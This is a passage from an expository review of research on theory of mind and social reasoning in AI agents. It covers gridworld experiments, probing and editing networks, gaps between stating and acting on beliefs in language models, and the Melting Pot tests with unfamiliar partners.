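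A simple rule would also solve this task. The dominant sees everything in the half of the map in front of it, and nothing blocks its view. If it faces north, it can see the food unless the food is further south than it is. Four such comparisons, one for each direction, always give the right answer. The dominant has no behaviour to predict either, because the penalty comes from the scoring and not from anything the dominant does. The learning agent can therefore treat the dominant as a marker of which half of the map is dangerous.

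The chimpanzees had to deal with barriers, and Labash and colleagues list the lack of barriers in their simulation as a limitation. Adding a wall after training would be a good test. An agent that followed the four comparisons would avoid food that was in front of the dominant but hidden behind the wall, while one that had learned something about lines of sight should take it. A goggles test would go further by letting the agent learn that it can see through blue walls but not red ones, then placing the dominant behind one or the other.

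### Opponents with mistaken beliefs

*Standoff*, a later gridworld by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024), makes simple rules much less useful. A player and an opponent face each other across five boxes. A large treat and a small one go into the boxes, and may then move from one box to another. Sometimes a wall blocks the opponent's view. When both are released, the opponent goes for the best treat it knows about. It is closer to the boxes, so it always wins if both choose the same treat. The player should therefore choose the best treat that the opponent will leave.

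For each treat, the opponent may know where it is, be wrong about where it is, or not know that it exists. This gives nine combinations. One might expect the player to do well by taking the large treat whenever the opponent has not seen it, but the following sequence shows why this can fail:

1. The large treat goes into box A while the wall blocks the opponent's view.
2. The small treat goes into box B in full view of the opponent.
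3. The treats swap places while the wall is up again.

The opponent now goes to box B for the small treat, which is the only one it knows about, and gets the large one by accident. The player should therefore settle for the small treat in box A.

Michelson and colleagues trained a neural network on thousands of these scenes by telling it the right box each time. The network only picks a box and does not move around the map. It reached at least 97% accuracy on the types of situation it had trained on. They then trained networks on both scenes without an opponent and scenes with one type of opponent. The networks that had seen only fully informed opponents did poorly when the opponent was uninformed or mistaken. Michelson and colleagues conclude that the network tends to learn shallow patterns.

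This failure is weaker evidence about the network than it would be about a chimpanzee. An informed opponent always takes the large treat, so the rule "take the small treat if there is an opponent" fits every training example. A chimpanzee already knows a lot about what happens when others can't see something, but this network started with no knowledge, and its training gave it no evidence that the opponent's view mattered.

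The follow-up by Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, addresses this by adding some simple examples of uninformed opponents. It also splits the task into modules that work out what the player sees and believes, what the opponent sees and believes, and what each will choose. With hand-written rules in every module, the program solves every trial. The researchers then replaced one module at a time with a neural network and trained it on the easier situations.

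Modules for what the player itself sees still worked in the hardest situations, which included all those with mistaken opponents. The module for the opponent's beliefs also worked in these situations when its training included the simple examples. The weakest module was the one that detects when the wall is blocking the opponent's view. When a network did this job, the program chose the right box in only 40% to 52% of the hardest trials, compared with 20% by chance. This is surprising, because the hand-written version only checks whether there is a wall in a certain place. But the network received feedback only on the final choice of box, never on whether the view was blocked, and it could get the easier situations right without detecting this properly.

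Michelson and colleagues also made the program use the same network for its own perceptions and beliefs as for the opponent's. Sharing the network builds in the step from one's own experience to someone else's, which the goggles test is meant to detect. This brought little or no improvement. One reason may be that the player always had a clear view, and so had no experience of missing something. Randomly hiding parts of the scene from the player helped with some modules, but not consistently.

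An agent could pass all of Standoff without a concept of belief. The opponent acts on where it last saw each treat, so the minimal theory of mind that Heyes favours would be enough to predict its choices.

### Reading a partner's target from a network

Besides studying behaviour, researchers can look inside an agent's network for information about other agents, as Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) did in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* In their game, three agents move around a flat area with three landmarks. They do best if each covers a different landmark and they don't collide, so it helps each agent to know where the other two will go.

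The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and used linear probes to predict from one agent's network which landmark another would end up at. The network's first hidden layer has 128 units, and their activity at a given moment is a list of 128 numbers, *h*. For each landmark *k*, the probe calculates a weighted sum, with weights *w*ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ:

score of landmark *k* = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

It then predicts the landmark with the highest score. On the quarter of episodes kept for testing, the probes were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

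Probes that used the agent's raw input did worse. The input must already contain all the information available to the hidden layer, so the network had rearranged that information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself, and its success would then show little about the network.

Matiisen and colleagues describe their agents as modelling the intentions of others, which seems overstated. The network has no memory, and its input includes the other agents' positions but not their speed or direction, so it cannot detect which way a partner is heading. Position alone can still help predict where a partner will go, because a partner near a landmark will often end up there. Consistent with this, the probes became more accurate as the episode went on.

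The researchers also tested the agents with unfamiliar partners. They placed a trained agent with two others that always went to the same two landmarks, leaving a third free. One agent had almost always gone to the same landmark in training. When that landmark was free, the group covered all three in 78% of episodes, but when either of the other two was free, it did so in only 5% or 2%. The agents had settled into fixed roles and did not adapt when another agent had taken their usual landmark.

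The two results come from agents with different training, so they don't show that any single agent knew where its partners were going and failed to use that information. Agents with fixed roles are useless for testing probes, because a probe can score well by always naming the same landmark. For the probe experiment, Matiisen and colleagues therefore used agents whose roles they had shuffled at the start of every training episode. These agents did about as well with the unfamiliar partners as with each other.

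In the food-competition gridworld, Labash and colleagues used probes to look for information in the network's activity about whether the dominant could see the food. They found it in three of the four versions of the agent, but only one version performed well, so at least two had the information and still did badly. Labash and colleagues suggest that these versions had difficulty turning it into the right movements. Information can also appear in a network as a by-product of some other calculation, and later layers may discard it. In the landmark game, the second hidden layer held less information about the partners' targets than the first, and a probe found none in the agent's actions.

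### Changing what the network represents

Editing a network's activity can show whether the agent uses a piece of information, and the probe's weights give the direction of the edit. Suppose a layer has just two units, with activity *h* = (0.9, 0.2), and a probe has weights *w* = (1, −1), where a positive score indicates that the dominant can see the food. The score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Subtracting 0.6 × *w* changes the activity to (0.3, 0.8) and the score to −0.5. The score now indicates that the dominant cannot see the food, although nothing in the world has changed. If the agent then goes for food that it would otherwise have avoided, the information was guiding its behaviour. If it behaves as before, it was probably relying on something else.

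An edit can also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the information, so researchers need to compare it with other edits. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They used probes to find where the network represented its plans, then edited the activity to make the agent follow a different plan. Edits to the route the agent planned to walk worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for edits based on untrained, random probes. Edits to where it planned to push the boxes worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for the random edits. The world contained only one agent, so the experiment concerns the agent's own plans and not its understanding of others.

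Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, applied the method to three types of driving program in simulated traffic: one that copies recorded drivers, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one that predicts the paths of several cars at once. Probes could read from the networks roughly where nearby cars would be up to four seconds later. But before a collision, the signal for the area right around the program's own car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The programs also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other cars, which should have made driving easier.

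The researchers then edited the prediction for a single car, for example to make the network represent it as moving into the program's own path. They used a second probe, in a later layer, to read where the program planned to drive. The plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for the first type of program, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third. This is good evidence that predictions about other cars feed into the program's plans. But the researchers only read the plan, and did not let the simulation run on to see whether the car would have swerved. They also edited only a prediction about where a car would be, which need not involve any idea of what its driver sees or wants.

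An experiment in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) comes closer to editing a belief. It uses a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that predicts sequences produced by interacting agents. The network learned to represent each agent's belief state in a separate part of its activity. The researchers replaced the representation for one agent with one from a different sequence, then compared the new predictions with those Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. Partial replacement gave predictions between the original ones and those from full replacement. ToMnet lacked this type of test, but this network also only predicts and does not act.

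Editing an agent that plays with others raises a further problem. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action also changes what every later decision is based on. If an edit makes one player defect, the other may retaliate, and the first may then respond to that. Checking only the next action would miss all of this, so the researchers let the game continue with the edit in place. Their edit removes information instead of reversing it, by subtracting the part of the activity that lies along the probe's weights:

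new *h* = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) × *w*

In the two-unit example, *h* · *w* is 0.7 and *w* · *w* is 2, so the new activity is (0.55, 0.55) and the score is zero. The score no longer shows whether the dominant sees the food. If the agent plays just as well without this information, the agent did not need it.

Editing a signal can show that it guides an agent's behaviour, but not what it represents. In the gridworld that Labash and colleagues built, "the food is in front of the dominant" and "the dominant can see the food" are always true at the same time, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other, and an edit changes both. Separating them requires a world where food can be in front of the dominant but hidden from it, for example by a wall. A researcher could fit the probe without any walls, then add a wall between the dominant and the food and check whether the signal changes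 to "cannot see". If it does, and if reversing that change makes the agent avoid the food again, then the agent is relying on something closer to what the dominant sees than to the direction the dominant is facing.

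## Stating what another agent believes and acting on it

When asked what another agent believes, a language-model agent may answer correctly but then act as though it had never considered the question. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which means correctly stating or predicting what another agent thinks or will do, from functional theory of mind, which means choosing the action that suits that agent. They argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken because they measure only the literal kind.

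### Doubts about written tests

The usual written test is a short story like that of Sally and Anne, with a question about what a character believes. Two papers from 2023, one by Kosinski and one by Bubeck and colleagues, reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on such tests, which suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models on its own. Other tests gave contradictory results. *ToMBench* (2024) compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

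The Sally-Anne story is very likely in language models' training data, so they may be answering from recall. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models sometimes write "this is a classic example of a false belief test" while working out the answer. This does not prove that they rely on recall, since a psychology student might say the same and still understand the story.

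Small changes to the story are a better check. Suppose Sally's basket and Anne's box are both made of glass. Sally will see the marble when she comes back and look in the box, but a model that has only learned the usual pattern will still answer "the basket". *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ullman and by Shapira and colleagues in which language models failed after small changes like this.

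The older questions have also become too easy for strong models. Tong and colleagues gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions, and average accuracy was between 90% and 100% on most questions of the established types. On questions about what someone else can perceive, however, median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer test, made up of questions that no model could have seen in training, on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance.

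Better questions can reduce these problems, but they still test only what a model says.

### Prediction and regret in rock, paper, scissors

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by comparing an agent's predictions with what its partner really does. Their definition also allows for predictions of beliefs or emotions, but in their experiments the measure is simply the percentage of moves predicted correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, which is the best payoff available against this partner minus the payoff obtained:

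regret = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*b*₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*b*ₙ − *r*ₙ)

Here *r*₁ is the agent's reward in the first round, and *b*₁ is what the best strategy against this partner would have earned in that round.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the partner always plays rock. The agent predicts rock every time, so its literal score is perfect. But it plays paper only 40% of the time, and rock and scissors 30% each. Its average reward is

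0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.1

Always playing paper would have earned 1 per round, so the regret is 0.9 per round, or 90 over 100 rounds. An agent that chose its moves at random would have a regret of 1 per round, so this agent does only 0.1 per round better despite its perfect predictions.

Riemer and colleagues found much the same when real models each played 100 rounds against a partner that never changed its move. The last column of the table gives the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions.

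| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played little better than at random. Choosing randomly and equally often among the three moves is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, and no opponent can exploit it, but it misses easy wins against a partner that has played rock 90 times in a row.

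The simple learning program predicts its partner's moves by counting past ones, and it learns from its rewards which of its own moves work best. It contains no language model. Its low regret shows that an agent can do well on the functional measure without a concept of a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define theory of mind by what an agent can do, not how it does it. Against such a simple partner, high regret is therefore more informative than low regret, because it shows that the agent failed to adapt, while low regret may only show that the agent learned from its rewards.

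The gap between predicting and playing also depends on how the researchers ask for the prediction. Mixtral reached 96.7% accuracy when it only had to supply the next word after a record of the earlier rounds. Language models are trained on a very similar task, and a text in which the partner has played "rock" 90 times is easy to continue. Mixtral's accuracy fell to 59.6% when it had to answer a question instead, and to 33.5%, no better than guessing, when it reasoned step by step before answering. With step-by-step reasoning, it played better than its predictions would have allowed.

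The same reversal appears with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It beat the simple program although it predicted only 63.7% of moves correctly. But when the partner's moves depended on what the model had just played, its regret rose to 0.906.

In another experiment, Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B what the partner's next move would be. The model only had to know that paper beats rock, yet its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximizing reward. At least some of these failures therefore do not come from misunderstanding the partner. Long prompts seem to contribute. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, removing either the record of past rounds or the table of payoffs reduced regret from 0.767 to less than 0.25.

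Riemer and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a game requires an agent to adapt to its partner. They pick two partners at random, work out the best reply to one, and play it against the other. The regret is how much less this reply scores than the best reply to the second partner would. In rock, paper, scissors, the reply wins a third of the time (regret 0), ties a third of the time (regret 1) and loses a third of the time (regret 2), so the average regret is 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always scores more against a partner that never changes its move, so the average is 0, and a model with high regret may just prefer to cooperate.

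### EnactToM: household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same distinction in situations where agents know different things. Its 300 tasks are set in a simulated 3D household and usually involve two or three agents. The agents have to achieve a physical result, such as getting a bowl onto the right table. Each agent has private information, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In half of the tasks, agents also have private goals.

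The goals include what the agents should know. K_B(*x*) means that agent B has seen or been told *x*, and K_C(K_B(*x*)) means that C knows that B knows it. The number of nested K's is the task's depth, which ranges from one to three. Software checks that each goal has the intended depth. The researchers also tested every task with all private information revealed and rejected any task the agents failed. This makes it less likely that agents later fail just because they cannot navigate or handle the objects.

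However, a task counts as solved once the physical part of the goal is true. The K's only supply the questions agents answer at the end, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. A team can therefore solve a task without achieving the nested knowledge that gives the task its depth.

Seven models tried each task three times. On the hard half of the tasks, no model solved any task in all three attempts, so every model scored 0.0%. On the direct questions about beliefs, the models averaged 45.0%.

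These two figures are calculated differently, because the 45.0% is an average over single attempts. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt succeeds three times in a row with probability *p*³, so 90% becomes 73%, 50% becomes 12.5%, and 5% becomes about 0.01%. Requiring three successes in a row filters out lucky results, but it also hides the difference between a model that rarely succeeds and one that never does. Gemini-Pro, for example, solved a fifth of the hard tasks once and none more than once.

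On the hard tasks, the gap is large under either rule. Over single attempts, the models solved an average of 5% of the tasks and answered 45% of the questions correctly. Under the all-three rule, the averages are 0% and 16%. Most models show no such gap on the standard tasks. The table gives averages over single attempts.

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
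|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini were better at answering than at acting on the standard tasks. (The percentages suggest that each half of the table rests on 40 tasks, and missing attempts by the last three models count as failures.)

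The way Juneja and colleagues made the hard tasks probably explains part of the difference. A language model wrote all the tasks, using earlier ones as examples. For the hard tasks, 90% of these examples were tasks that current models had failed, against 80% for the standard tasks. This favours situations where models act badly, whether or not they can answer questions about them. The questions about the hard tasks also seem to have been easier, since average accuracy was 45%, up from 19% on the standard tasks. The results show that models can answer well and act badly in the same situation, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

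### Decrypto: hints for a partner and an eavesdropper

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, use a board game with much simpler demands. There are no rooms or objects to keep track of, only words. Alice and Bob play against Eve:

1. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, for example "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane".
2. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits from 1 to 4, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit. "Bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff" would fit this code.
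3. Bob and Eve each guess the code. Bob knows the keywords, and Eve doesn't.
4. Everyone then sees the code, so Eve gradually learns what kind of hint goes with each digit.

Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns, and lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice. Alice therefore has to consider what Bob can work out from her hints and what Eve can work out from the same hints and all the earlier ones. The researchers count Bob's mistakes, Eve's interceptions and the number of turns.

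Pairs of humans played ten games against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve and won 40% of them. Lupu and colleagues then replaced Bob with a language model and replayed these games using the same human hints. Claude 3.7 won 17%, DeepSeek-R1 7%, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B 3% each. With so few games, only the large differences are informative.

Two simple programs that choose words by statistical similarity did better as a team than any of the language models tested, but they never won with a human as Alice. Like agents in self-play, they do well together because they share habits, in this case similar word associations.

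During the game, the researchers also asked the players about beliefs, as others have done in Among Us. One test copies an experiment in which a child finds pencils in a sweet box and has to say what another child would expect to find there. Eve first guessed the keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers then revealed the keywords and asked what she had thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would think they were. Most models' answers reflected that neither could have known the real keywords, but they matched Eve's original guess at most 10% of the time. Requiring a match may be unfair, because the model could not see its earlier guess and had to come up with the same four words again, whereas a child remembers expecting sweets.

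In a more damaging test, Alice had to predict Eve's guess after giving hints. All the models except Llama 3.1-70B predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would find the code, but she found it about 52% of the time. They even predicted it on the first turn, when Eve can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Reminding Alice that Eve does not know the keywords made no difference. Here the stated belief is itself wrong, apparently because the models answer from what they know rather than what Eve knows. Their actions do not fit the belief either, since a player who expects Eve to find the code should choose different hints.

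Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and o1 did worse on these belief tests than the older Llama model. The abstract of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still called these reasoning models state-of-the-art when the paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### MOSAIC: guiding or misleading a partner

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) describes a test called MOSAIC, in which an agent named Marie knows which of two boxes contains a reward and a second agent, the participant, does not. Over ten rounds, both can move, turn and change their facial expressions, and after every third round the participant can ask Marie a question. At the end, the box closer to the participant opens. Marie's task is to help the participant in cooperative games and mislead it in competitive ones.

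In half of the games, the prompt gives Marie theory-of-mind level 1, so she should take the participant's beliefs into account. In the other half, she has level 0 and should act directly on her own preferences. The participant is predicted to find the reward in cooperative games at either level. In competitive games, it should choose the wrong box at level 1, because Marie deceives it, but find the reward at level 0, because Marie reveals the location by walking towards the reward. The main score is the share of games that end as predicted, out of 50 games of each type.

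Yan and colleagues tested eleven open models that process both images and text. None scored significantly above 0.5 in any type of game, and several scored significantly below it. PCM-LLM, an earlier system by the same team, combines a language model with a hand-designed module that represents other agents' beliefs and selects actions. It scored 0.90 and 0.84 in the cooperative games, and 0.92 at level 0 and 0.70 at level 1 in the competitive ones.

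Other measures show where the models went wrong. They track whether Marie moves towards the reward, where she looks, and whether the participant's choice follows these signals. The last measure ranges from −1, if the participant always does the opposite, to 1, if it always follows them. The largest model, InternVL-14B, gave clear signals in the cooperative games, but the participant's choices were unrelated to them. In one game, Qwen3-VL-8B as Marie correctly told the participant that the treasure was in the light box. The participant acknowledged this and then took its only step towards the dark box, probably because it tended to move that way in every game.

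These results are weak evidence about belief tracking. Games in which the participant reaches neither box count as failures, so three models that hardly moved scored close to zero, which doesn't show that they misunderstood anything. A model also gets no credit in competitive games at level 0 if it ignores its assigned level and deceives the participant. PCM-LLM shows that a program can solve the task, but its extra module helps with movement and planning as well as with beliefs. Yan and colleagues tested no humans and no models above 15 billion parameters.

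### Why models fail to act on beliefs

A model that answers correctly but acts badly may have trouble with planning, memory or communication. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures in the household tasks and attributed 37 to agents mishandling who knows what. In one case, an agent opened the fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. In another, the only agent that knew the right table wasted its first message on a teammate it could not reach. A model could make either mistake even if it knew what its teammates believed, because it also has to plan whom to tell, and when, with very few messages. When the private information could include advice on how to coordinate, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, so planning is a large part of the difficulty.

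Memory also matters in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models on the game. Even the best models had trouble tracking the state of the game over many turns, and they played better when the prompt presented the information differently. Some agents may also choose not to help. *ToMAS* (2026), a study of failures in teams of language models, mentions evidence that capable models can coordinate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping.

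One way to separate these explanations is to give a model one missing piece of information and see whether it then succeeds. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) did this in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker wins if the choices match; otherwise the hider wins. The opponents are programs that update their beliefs about the other player by fixed rules, so the researchers know exactly what each opponent believes at every moment.

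When GPT-5.4 inferred the opponent's beliefs from past rounds, its answers had about twice the squared error of a program that always answers "50%". When told what the opponent believed, it chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, compared with 66.7% without this information. It could also do the necessary calculations when given the opponent's rules. Its weakness in this game was therefore inferring beliefs from behaviour, not using them. Llama-3 had the opposite problem in rock, paper, scissors, where it often failed to act on a move it had been told in advance.

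Xie and colleagues also had models write down a prediction and the best reply to it before acting, which helped some models but not all. As hider, GPT-5.4 gained about 9 points per 50-round match against one type of opponent, but as seeker it showed no clear gain. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, lost more than 25 points in each role against another opponent.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that newer models can act on beliefs. In its version of the Sally-Anne test, the model has to create beliefs instead of inferring them. For example, it might have to make Sally think that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. It can do this by sending her out of the room, moving the marble, and bringing her back. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once. GPT-5 succeeded in about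 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, although its results varied more between settings, such as a hospital or a hotel.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about the same beliefs. On the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it had to answer questions. They could not confirm any difference for GPT-5, so the gap between stating and acting seems to vary between language models. But these tasks leave out much of what made the other tests hard. The characters do not act on their own, and the model always knows what they have seen, so it never has to infer a belief from behaviour or decide whom to tell with a limited number of messages.

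None of these experiments includes a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, which played the orchard and river games described earlier, so it is unclear how large the gap still is in current models.

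## Playing with unfamiliar partners: the Melting Pot tests

Agents that trained together can do well in self-play just because they share habits, so a high score may not carry over to unfamiliar partners. In Pure Coordination in the Matrix, an eight-player gridworld game, players collect resources in three colours, and when two of them meet, they earn most if both have collected the same colour. No colour is better than another, so a team can succeed through a shared habit, such as always collecting red. One team of reinforcement-learning agents averaged 4.4 points per player in self-play. When placed individually with seven strangers who all collected the same colour, the team's members averaged 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6 points, depending on the colour. Agents that had trained with those strangers scored between 3.2 and 3.7, so higher scores were possible.

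In a game where one player's gain is another's loss, self-play scores are even less informative, because the average is always zero however well or badly everyone plays.

Pure Coordination belongs to Melting Pot, a set of tests from Google's AI company DeepMind designed to measure how well agents cope with players they have never met. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe Melting Pot in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021).

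### How a scenario is built

The design fits into one line:

substrate + background population = scenario

The substrate is the physical part of the world: its map, objects and rules. The test designers supply the background population, whose players Leibo and colleagues call bots. The focal players are the ones being tested. Building a new substrate takes about as much work as building a new computer game, but designers can turn an existing substrate into many different tests by changing the bots.

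They make the bots in three steps:

1. **Specification.** The designers decide how a bot should behave and choose rewards that will teach it to do so, such as a reward for playing rock. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple habits and write a short script that switches between them when certain events occur.
2. **Training.** The bots will also face players they have never met. The designers therefore train them alongside other bots, some of which receive the game's normal rewards and so probably behave like future focal players.
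3. **Quality control.** Each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some familiar and some not. The designers reject it if it does not behave as intended.

The last step shows how a bot behaves with other bots, but it may behave differently with an agent of another kind.

Researchers may train the focal agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but not with the background population. The agents are not told the rules. Researchers may otherwise use any training method, including one that shows agents the other players' views and rewards. In the test, each agent has only its own view and its network no longer changes, but it can still adapt within an episode if it remembers what the others have done.

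### Scores and modes

The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average total reward of the focal players:

focal per-capita return = (*c*₁*R*₁ + *c*₂*R*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*R*ₙ) / *m*

Here *n* is the number of players and *m* is the number of focal players. *R*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected total reward in an episode, averaged over the random choice of focal agents and bots. *c*ᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot. If three focal players collect 20, 10 and 6 apples and a bot collects 40, the score is (20 + 10 + 6)/3 = 12.

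Since the bots' rewards don't count toward the score, agents can score well by exploiting them. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, a single focal player joins seven bots that nearly always cooperate. Agents trained to maximize their own reward scored between 21 and 31, while agents trained to maximize the group's reward scored about 6. A high score therefore does not mean that an agent treats its partners well. Leibo and colleagues suggest also recording the bots' rewards, as a hint of how the agents might affect people.

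There are three main modes, although some scenarios have equal numbers of focal players and bots:

- In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots. This usually tests whether their cooperation survives the arrival of a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, bots outnumber the focal players, who may have to pick up the local conventions.
- In universalisation mode, there are no bots, and copies of a single focal agent fill every position. This answers the question "What if everyone behaved like that?"

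Universalisation differs from self-play, in which the players are different agents that trained together. If each has learned a fixed job, the team can do well in self-play but fail when every player is a copy of the same specialist. This happened in a game about chemical reactions, discussed in the section on division of labour.

### The 2021 experiment

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues used it to test three learning algorithms: A3C and V-MPO, which are general-purpose methods, and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. Each algorithm had a selfish version, in which agents learned from their own reward, and a reward-sharing version, in which they learned from the group's average. Every agent trained for a billion steps. The researchers ran each algorithm only once on each substrate, so it is unclear how much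 the results depended on luck.

V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. The reward-sharing versions did worse overall than the selfish ones, even though they often did better in self-play. In the stag hunt, for example, reward-sharing OPRE scored 41.6 in self-play but only 2.4 when visiting bots that hunted hares. Leibo and colleagues explain that reward-sharing agents had only learned to cooperate, which left them open to exploitation. But this agent also scored just 16.4 among bots that hunted stags, where cooperating was the right choice. Leibo and colleagues also mention that reward-sharing agents can become lazy, because they earn points when others do the work, and this may have contributed to the low scores.

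The selfish version of OPRE scored 29.5 in self-play, 34.1 among stag hunters and 26.4 among hare hunters. These scores are consistent with successful adaptation, but also with always hunting hares, because a hare in this version of the game is worth the same whatever the partner does.

### An orchard with strangers

Commons Harvest: Open is a game for 16 players, who earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Whether an eaten apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. With at least three, the chance is 2.5% per step (an average wait of 40 steps). With two it is 0.5% (200 steps), and with one it is 0.1% (1,000 steps, the length of a whole episode). With none, the apple never grows back. A lone player would have no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until just before the end, but in a group, a player who leaves it may just lose it to someone else.

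Both scenarios with strangers are in resident mode. In one, 14 focal players share the orchard with two bots, and in the other, ten share it with six. The bots pick apples without restraint and often fire beams at other players. The table gives the focal per-capita returns that Leibo and colleagues report. The exploiter is a selfish A3C agent trained directly on the scenario where it is tested.

| Agent | Self-play | With 2 bots | With 6 bots | Copies of one agent |
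|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-sharing V-MPO | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 65.9 |
| Selfish V-MPO | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| Exploiter | – | 16.1 | 16.5 | – |
| Random moves | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 30.3 |

In self-play, the reward-sharing agents collected about four times as many apples as the selfish ones. The selfish agents did worse than players moving at random, presumably because random players eat more slowly and leave more apples to regrow. But the reward-sharing agents lost most of their advantage when two strangers joined them, and all of it when six did.

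Some of this loss would affect any team, whatever its social ability, because the bots eat apples and attack other players. The designers intended players to fire at bots that come too close to a patch, but agents that trained only with restrained partners had little reason to learn this. It is also unclear how well a perfectly adapted team could do. The exploiter should give a rough upper limit, but it is selfish and also strips the orchard, so with two bots it scored lower than the reward-sharing agents.

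The selfish agents' steady score of about 16 isn't evidence of skill with strangers either, because they had already learned to play as if everyone around them was greedy, and the bots did play greedily.

An agent's score can also fall because it adapts to its partners. Guo and colleagues used an extended version of this game, in which Claude Opus 5.5 lost its advantage when it played with four other models. Its agent still picked apples at their most valuable stage, but stopped leaving any to regrow. It wrote in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." This was reasonable given how the other models played, but all-Claude teams reached much the same conclusion about each other from the third of five rounds onwards, so the note may reflect a general lesson about sharing an orchard more than a judgement of these particular partners.

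### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added full support for games in which players have different roles, such as groups that prefer different kinds of berry. The suite later became the basis for a contest, which the next section describes.

Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per substrate, and the ranking changed. A revised version of A3C came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last. They think the main reason is a component that rescales rewards during training, which only V-MPO had in 2021 but all three had this time. If they are right, V-MPO's earlier lead had little to do with how well it played with strangers. Reward-sharing agents still did worse overall, but they now performed best in several games, including the open orchard and the stag hunt.

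The new results also revealed problems with comparing scores across games. Because some games give far more points than others, the researchers convert each return to a scale from 0, for the worst agent, to 1, for the best:

normalised score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

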